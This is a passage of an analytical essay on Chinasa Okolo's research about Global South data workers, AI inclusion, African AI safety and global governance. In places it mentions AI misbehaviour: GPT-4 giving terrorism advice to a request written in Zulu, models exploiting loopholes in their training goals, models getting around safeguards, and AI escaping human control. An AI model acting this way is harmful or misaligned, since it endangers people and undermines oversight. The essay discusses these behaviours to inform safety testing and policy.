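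Du and Okolo call this case-by-case approach "whack-a-mole" and propose broader remedies. They want international bodies to settle who is responsible for outsourced workers, and regional bodies such as the African Union to issue binding rules. They say governments should enforce existing labour laws and write new ones for data work, covering mental health care, paid leave, collective bargaining and the right to know what the work is for. Until then, they want companies to let workers switch away from harmful tasks and give them seats on oversight boards with real authority.

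One objection is that stricter rules will drive the jobs elsewhere. Other governments could easily conclude that Kenya lost the work to Ghana because of the lawsuits, though the move does not prove this. Okolo does not address the objection directly in either article, but her call for regional rules is a partial answer. Kenya and Ghana both belong to the African Union, so under shared rules a company would gain less by moving between them. It could still move to the Philippines, and the African Union has had trouble getting its members to ratify treaties.

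Okolo and Tano go further and propose that American companies follow American standards on wages and working conditions wherever they outsource, so that moving from one poor country to another would save them nothing. Applying American wage standards could end much of the outsourcing, since the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is more than three and a half times what the Kenyan workers earned. The case is stronger for health and safety standards, because a company could provide counselling and shorter shifts for workers who view graphic material and still spend far less than it would at home.

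Some employers pay more. Okolo and Tano cite Karya, founded by former Microsoft researchers, which they say pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage for data work and gives them royalties. It has offered training to over 20,000 workers. Karya is good evidence that fair pay is possible, but it is small and attracts clients who care about fairness, so we can't conclude from it that the rest of the industry would keep its jobs at those rates.

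### Assist, don't replace

Automation could end data workers' jobs whatever governments do. Du and Okolo want companies to use it to help workers, for example by blurring graphic images before a moderator sees them, and to "reimagine" workers' roles rather than replace them. They give several examples of automated moderation failing outside English. In one, according to a leaked Facebook document, algorithms had wrongly removed nonviolent Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. They also expect automated moderation to have trouble with Sheng, a form of Swahili that changes quickly.

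These examples are a good argument for continuing to involve people who know the language, but they come from older systems. In 2024 Okolo and Tano wrote that tasks needing cultural sensitivity "will always depend on human intelligence", but language models have since improved too quickly for "always" to be a safe prediction.

Partial automation can also make the job worse. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* argues that AI adds to moderators' burden, because people must still correct its errors and identify the most disturbing content. If a filter handles all the spam and insults, moderators spend their day on the rest. Full automation would spare them that exposure, as Du and Okolo partly acknowledge, but it would take away their income. Du and Okolo propose having workers advise on decisions that need local knowledge. That would be better work, though probably for far fewer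 people.

### Jobs without control

Better conditions would not change who owns the systems data workers help build. Okolo addressed this as a doctoral student in a 2021 workshop paper, *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, written with Chan and two other co-authors. They argued that including people from poorer countries in AI is not enough unless it also redistributes power.

A Kenyan worker might outline pedestrians in photographs for a self-driving car company, which pays her once for each task. The company then owns the labelled images, the model it trains on them and the income from the cars. She learns little that would help her get a better job, and may never find out what the labels were for. Hiring a thousand more people like her would bring more wages to Kenya, but it wouldn't give anybody there a say in what the company builds. Chan and colleagues compare this to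 colonial economies, in which colonised people supplied the labour while European companies kept the profitable businesses.

Chan and colleagues' evidence on profit is weaker than their argument. They compare a wage of about $8 a day at Samasource (now Sama) with the $19 million the company "made" in 2019, and call the difference a "massive profit disparity". Okolo repeated the comparison in a handbook chapter she wrote alone in 2023, but gave the company's figure as $25 million in revenue. Revenue has to cover wages, so it isn't the same as profit, and one person's daily pay would look small next to a whole company's annual income almost anywhere. Chan and colleagues also concede that $8 may be a living wage in some places. A better test would be what share of a labelling contract's price reaches the workers.

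Chan and colleagues have firmer evidence on research laboratories. A 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 62 AI labs run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It found that 68% of the labs were abroad, but 68% of the staff worked in the United States. Only four labs were in Africa and none were in South America. Chan and colleagues conclude that the foreign labs were half as well staffed on average, but the gap was larger. About 42 foreign labs shared 32% of the staff and 20 American labs shared 68%, so the average foreign lab had less than a quarter of the staff of an American one.

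Companies usually open a lab abroad by buying a start-up, partnering with a university or moving their own people there. Acquisitions and partnerships favour cities that already have a technology industry, and moving staff can fill the senior jobs with outsiders. Chan and colleagues note that Google recruited someone from Senegal, who was working at Facebook in California, to head its lab in Accra. They want local people in management, where companies decide what to research.

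Chan and colleagues also propose a much more ambitious policy, an AI version of import substitution, in which a government protects and subsidises new domestic industries until they can compete with imports. They credit import substitution with much of South Korea's growth, and suggest that poorer countries invest in AI education and infrastructure, fund local developers and limit how much foreign companies can profit. They admit that such policies can fail badly without skilled workers and a capable state. Many economists also credit exports with much of South Korea's success, and exporting would be harder for a country whose developers depend on foreign chips and cloud services.

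Okolo's 2023 chapter repeats much of the 2021 paper but drops import substitution. It puts more weight on labour protection and on helping data labellers move into designing and building models. This plan is more modest, and a company could start on it without waiting for a government to build an industry.

### Power, computers and people

Many poorer countries lack things they need to build their own AI, including widespread internet access. In their 2026 chapter, Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 source reporting that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide and 27% in low-income countries. Low internet use means fewer customers, and it also leaves developers with less digital text and speech to train on.

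Electricity is an even more basic requirement. Okolo hopes that investment in AI will improve power supplies. But a new data centre also uses power that homes and clinics need, so the benefit depends on whether somebody builds extra capacity.

Okolo and Raji also cite a 2024 forecast that training a leading AI model would cost $1 billion by 2027, and a 2025 count in which almost half of the world's data centres were in the United States. The count understates or overstates the gap in computing power, depending on how large the data centres are. The cost of a leading model is a poor guide to what most African developers need to spend, since they can adapt models that others have released for free. Adapting a model is much cheaper, but its original developers still make the initial choices about data and languages.

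Trained people are scarce too, and many leave. Okolo and Raji trace the shortage to primary school, citing a 2022 estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Universities often lack computers and specialist teachers, and foreign companies can offer graduates better pay. Okolo and Raji also cite a 2023 figure that 42% of top AI researchers work abroad, but the figure is global, so it can't measure Africa's losses. They see some progress in Lagos, Johannesburg and other cities that a 2021 study identified as growing centres of AI talent.

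Okolo made a similar argument about the minerals that AI hardware depends on in her 2026 *Science* column, "Global majority countries must embed critical minerals into AI governance". A country that exports ore and imports finished computers is in much the same position as one that exports labelled data and imports finished models. But minerals give governments more bargaining power, because a company can move a labelling contract to another country in a few months but can't move a cobalt deposit. Governments can use that power only if buyers have few other suppliers, and people living near the mines still bear the pollution.

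### Whose language, whose categories?

Data from the Global South can also be missing or misleading. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that image-recognition models identified bridegrooms less accurately in photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in American ones, because the main training collections came mostly from the United States and Europe. Hiring labellers in Africa would not necessarily fix this. Okolo and Tano point out that clients often tell workers to use American racial categories that make little sense where they live. In those cases, the company makes no use of what the workers know about their own countries.

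The problem is worse for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training AI. Okolo's 2023 conference paper "The Promise and Perils of Generative AI" examined generative AI in Africa, and in 2024 she and Tano called for more inclusive language technology in a separate Brookings article. In 2025, Abigail Oppong, Hellina Nigatu and Okolo studied gender bias in language models using Twi, from Ghana, and Amharic, from Ethiopia. Amharic marks gender in its grammar but Twi does not, so a model translating a Twi sentence about a doctor into English may have to choose between "he" and "she" with no clue in the original, and can fall back on a stereotype. A test designed for English could easily miss this kind of bias.

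More data would help, but Okolo also cares about who collects it and on what terms. Chan and colleagues cite as a good example Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, which rejects "shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators or consumers". *African Data Ethics*, a 2025 paper by Teanna Barrett, Okolo and four others, draws principles in the same spirit from 50 documents. They include challenging imbalances of power, investing in local data institutions and letting communities decide how others use their data.

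Under the last of these principles, Twi speakers who recorded their language for a company could set conditions on the use of their recordings or refuse it altogether. If they refused, models would go on working badly in Twi. A local institution could partly avoid this by licensing the recordings cheaply to Ghanaian developers and charging foreign companies more.

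## Why does she say global AI governance and AI safety leave out most of the world?

Okolo argues that a few rich countries and their technology companies write the international rules for AI and then invite everyone else to sign. She also thinks Western AI safety researchers decide which dangers matter and look for them mostly in English.

### From a seat at the table to a part in the drafting

Okolo first made a modest request for the Global South to be included in roundtables, working groups and advisory bodies. She made it in *AI in the Global South* (2023), published on the opening day of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. She also wanted the White House to seek out these countries as it planned its own international work on AI.

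By 2026 Okolo wanted a larger role for Global Majority countries. She and Raji write that these countries should help originate agreements, instead of only observing or signing what others have drafted. Negotiators settle most of a treaty before anyone signs it, so a country that joins late can usually only accept the text or stay out.

Okolo and Raji's main example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international agreement on AI. By July 2025, ten months after it opened for signature, 16 countries had signed, none of them in the Global Majority. But Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had all taken part in the drafting, the role Okolo and Raji ask for, and still had not signed. Some may have signed since. The example is stronger for Africa, because no African country took part in the drafting.

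African governments did originate the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of the Kigali summit in April 2025. The African Union's secretariat and 49 of its 55 members endorsed it, along with a proposed $60 billion fund for AI. But the declaration isn't binding, and the proposal doesn't guarantee the money. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) also found that the declaration paid much more attention to AI's potential for development than to its wider risks.

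Exclusion also varies by forum. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics came from a body with 194 member states. Fewer countries adhere to the OECD's principles. Egypt is the only African country among the nine Global Majority countries that Okolo and Raji list as members or adherents.

### Who would pay?

Okolo and Raji propose regional hubs for AI governance in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. The Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024, is a precedent, and AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* describes another at the University of Cape Town. Britain and Canada fund the AI4D programme, so the independence such hubs offer still relies partly on foreign aid.

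They also suggest that a specialised body could sell "AI development bonds" to pay for research. A bond is a loan, so if the body sold $100 million of ten-year bonds at 7% interest, it would owe investors $7 million every year and the $100 million at the end. A data centre might earn that much, but a policy institute would not, so taxpayers or donors would have to repay the loan. The closest precedent is probably the vaccine bonds that an international finance facility has sold since 2006, which donor governments promised to repay. Those bonds made aid money available sooner.

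Among the proposals, rotating leadership has the best-known precedents, in the G7 and G20. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2025. The host bears much of the cost and shapes the agenda but cannot make other members agree to anything. Okolo and Raji also want regional working groups with "real decision-making power", which would require powerful countries to give up some of their own.

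Measuring inclusion would be the cheapest of their proposals, but they don't say what to measure. Recording which countries proposed wording and how much of it made it into the final text would be better than counting attendance, because a government can invite many people who have no influence on that text.

### Is AI safety too Western?

In *A new writing series* (2025), Okolo introduced a set of Brookings articles on AI safety outside the West. She objected that common tests of AI models, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, assume Western knowledge and mostly use English. She also wrote that safety discussions had "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" at the expense of harms that people already suffer.

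One of Okolo's remedies is to test AI models on a wider range of exams. AI companies have advertised their models' scores on the bar exam for US lawyers. She suggests also using regional exams such as the West African Senior School Certificate Examination, which students take at the end of secondary school.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the bar exam but 60% on a West African exam paper on government. A school in Lagos would learn from the second score, but not from the first, that the model is a poor tutor for that subject. This matters somewhat for safety, because confident wrong answers can do harm, but a score on Thailand's medical licensing exam, which she also suggests, would matter more.

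But the West African school-leaving exam doesn't include dangerous requests, such as asking for help with a bomb, so a good mark doesn't show whether a model would refuse them. The exam is also mostly in English, so a model could pass every paper and still give dangerous advice in another language. For example, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) report in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when the request was in Zulu.

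To find that weakness, testers could give a model the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Zulu. If it refused 98 in English and 60 in Zulu, they would have found a serious gap that school exams couldn't reveal. Okolo describes the exams as tests of capability, so she isn't confusing them with safety tests, but her complaint about English needs evidence from safety tests more than from exams.

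Her claim that attention to existential risk crowds out attention to present harms is harder to check, because she does not measure either. Contributors to her series disagreed about it. At the launch event, recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke called the AI safety movement "technological theology" that ignores the damage data centres do in the Pacific. Jam Kraprayoon wanted rich countries to work with Southeast Asia against cyberattacks that advanced AI could make easier. Maia Levy Daniel said that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety".

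One difficulty is that many present harms go unrecorded. At a panel in India in February 2026, Okolo cited automated grading systems that had caused problems for students at African universities. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), she added that searching for "Africa" in AI incident databases brings up results about African Americans. This gap supports her case for better records, but it also means she can't show how common these harms are.

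### Her part in the International AI Safety Report

Okolo has also worked in the field she criticises. She was a named writer on the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and she contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. She does not list the 2026 edition among her publications. Dozens of experts worked on these reports, so their conclusions should not be attributed to her.

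The 2025 edition covers bias, job losses and the global divide in AI research, as well as biological attacks and loss of control. It came out two weeks before her article arguing that the field neglects present harm, so at least one prominent account of AI safety already covered present harms as well as future risks.

### Severe risks, measured in Africa

Three months after Okolo wrote about "speculative" risks, she, Wiaterek and Abungu warned in an article that advanced AI could cause "human extinction". They think the effects of advanced AI could be worse in Africa than elsewhere, and that African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to other dangers. Okolo and her co-authors want the Africa AI Council, which the Kigali summit endorsed, to gather the continent's existing experts into a temporary working group. A permanent regional task force would follow, to check that models meet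 safety standards. They prefer a regional body because building national ones could take two years or more.

They also write that Africa is excluded from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and so misses information about risks. Kenya was in fact a founding member, but it is still the only African one, according to Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026).

Africa has little AI safety expertise to build on. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found that only 26.8% of the states it measured had taken concrete steps on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. A contributor to *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an online discussion, estimated that no more than ten people in Africa work on AI safety, which is too low but not absurdly so.

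Nine researchers, with Okolo eighth on the list, then asked what a severe risk would look like on the continent. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, begin with the question of how much damage counts as severe:

| Who set the threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
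| New York's AI safety law | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| California's AI safety law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP |

They chose a percentage because the same loss hurts a poor country more. Damage of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but over 150% of Kenya's. Under their rule, a loss counts as severe at about $180 billion in Britain, $6.5 billion in Kenya and $41 million in São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

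Even 5% may be too high. A ransomware attack in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, yet Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan put its cost at 2.4% of GDP. (Their figure for Africa, where they say cybercrime cost 10% of GDP or $4.12 billion in 2021, must be wrong, because Kenya's GDP alone is about $130 billion.)

The preprint's main argument is that safety test results from one place may not hold in another. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose such a tool gave bad advice about an outbreak in one case out of fifty. It would look safe in a well-staffed hospital where doctors caught nearly all the mistakes. But only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has about a third of the health workers that the World Health Organization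 considers necessary. In a clinic with one overworked nurse, the same mistakes could reach patients and the outbreak could spread. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend systems that fail safely even when nobody is watching them.

They reach a different conclusion about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. They find no distinctly African cause of it. A model that has learned to exploit loopholes in its training goal will do so in Lagos as well as in London. Deployment in Africa could still expose a hidden fault, because people there would use the model in situations its training did not cover. If this conclusion is right, much of the misalignment research done in California is useful in Africa too, even if its authors are Western.

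The preprint also treats severe risk differently from Okolo's February 2025 article. It counts a harm as severe only if the harm comes suddenly and would not have happened without advanced AI. Years of unfair grading would not qualify, although she said the field neglects present harms of that sort. Someone can want more attention for slow harms and also want Africa to prepare for sudden ones. But the preprint, unlike the earlier article, does not treat catastrophe as a distraction.

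### How speculative are these risks now?

The word "speculative" was debatable in early 2025 and fits poorly now. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that safety evaluations of the most advanced models commonly reveal high-risk capabilities, including carrying out cyberattacks, giving access to dangerous knowledge and getting around safeguards. The newest models are even better at finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

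African countries face these dangers even though they have no leading AI companies. Hospitals in Accra and Chicago use much of the same software, and criminals can attack both. An engineered virus would reach Africa too, where there are fewer doctors to treat the sick. An AI system that escaped human control would also endanger countries that had not been invited to the summits. Africans therefore have at least as much reason as anyone else to want researchers to concentrate on the worst cases, and a laboratory in London that prevents a pandemic protects Nigerians even if it didn't consult them.

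This is a good answer to the view that existential risk is a Western preoccupation, but it weakens Okolo's case for inclusion much less. If a model gives terrorists better help in Zulu than in English, anyone with a translation tool can exploit that, including someone planning an attack in America. Testing models in African languages therefore helps prevent severe harm, and the people best placed to do it are mostly in Africa.

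African governments, meanwhile, have not been distracted by existential risk. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies or policies of 13 countries. All 13 strategies strongly emphasized development, but the researchers rated attention to safety high in two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable systems.

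Okolo's complaint was about the global discussion, so this doesn't refute it. But it suggests that giving African governments more influence would not automatically produce more work on safety of any kind. The study is only a partial check on her work, because its authors thank her for comments and cite the preprint she co-wrote. They also rated the documents by their own judgment. Still, their conclusion fits the 2025 proposal for a regional task force better than her earlier critique.

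### What happened at the summits

The annual AI summits were a natural test of whether present harms would get more attention if existential risk got less. The first was called the AI Safety Summit. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the official series to be held in a Global Majority country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift from safety towards the spread and adoption of AI.

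The summit fell short of what Okolo had hoped for. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) write in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, but left civil society out of the main discussions. The dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel, which discussed some of these exclusions, took place in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. Nalwoga writes in *India AI Impact Summit* that African countries had joined the preparatory working groups but were poorly represented at the event.

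Alanoca and Okolo saw the summits move away from both governance and safety, towards innovation and promoting national AI companies. When the summits dropped existential risk, much of the attention went to businesses rather than present harm, so existential risk had not been the main obstacle to discussing that harm.

She had worried about company influence before the summit. In *Multilateralism* (2026), an interview for the AI Now Institute, she said that someone from a large AI company is always at the policy meetings she attends. She warned that a company might offer a government low prices for the first few years, then charge more than it could afford once people depended on the system. She advised governments that were considering a system to first ask their peers which ones had worked, a step that would cost little and require nobody's permission.

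The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want its organisers to include civil society in planning the agenda, choose dates that suit more people and help participants who can't afford to stay in one of the world's most expensive cities. Okolo wrote another 2026 article, with Vidisha Mishra and Imane Bello, titled "We've Spent Four Years Talking About Governing AI. Geneva Has to Actually Do It."

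Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the subject of Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026). The dialogue is open to every UN member, so it is closer to what Okolo asked for in 2023 than the summits are. She works for the UN's digital technology office, so she has a professional interest in the dialogue's success. Countries that take part still depend on evidence produced by others. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence.

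### Sharing the benefits

In "The High Cost of U.S. Absence from Global AI Partnerships" (2025) and a 2026 *Lawfare* article on American priorities, Okolo pressed the United States to take part in international capacity-building, which helps countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need for AI. American officials in India mainly promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models. Buying these gives a country more capacity, but it may then find it hard to switch suppliers.

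Okolo has also co-written three reports on access to AI and its benefits, two with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and one with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Each had at least eight authors, so none is a statement of her own position. Benefit sharing can mean giving poorer countries computing power, access to models or a share of AI's earnings. These options carry different risks. A country that receives a powerful model to run on its own computers could misuse it or fail to protect it from theft, risks that don't arise from sharing money. The 2025 Oxford report refers to this problem in its title, "AI Benefit-Sharing Framework: Balancing Access and Safety".

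A bargain could address both concerns. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without leading AI companies could similarly accept safety rules in exchange for access. But the nuclear powers kept their own weapons, and many countries still resent this. An AI agreement that restricted only the recipients would repeat the arrangement Okolo objects to, in which the countries with the technology write rules for the rest.
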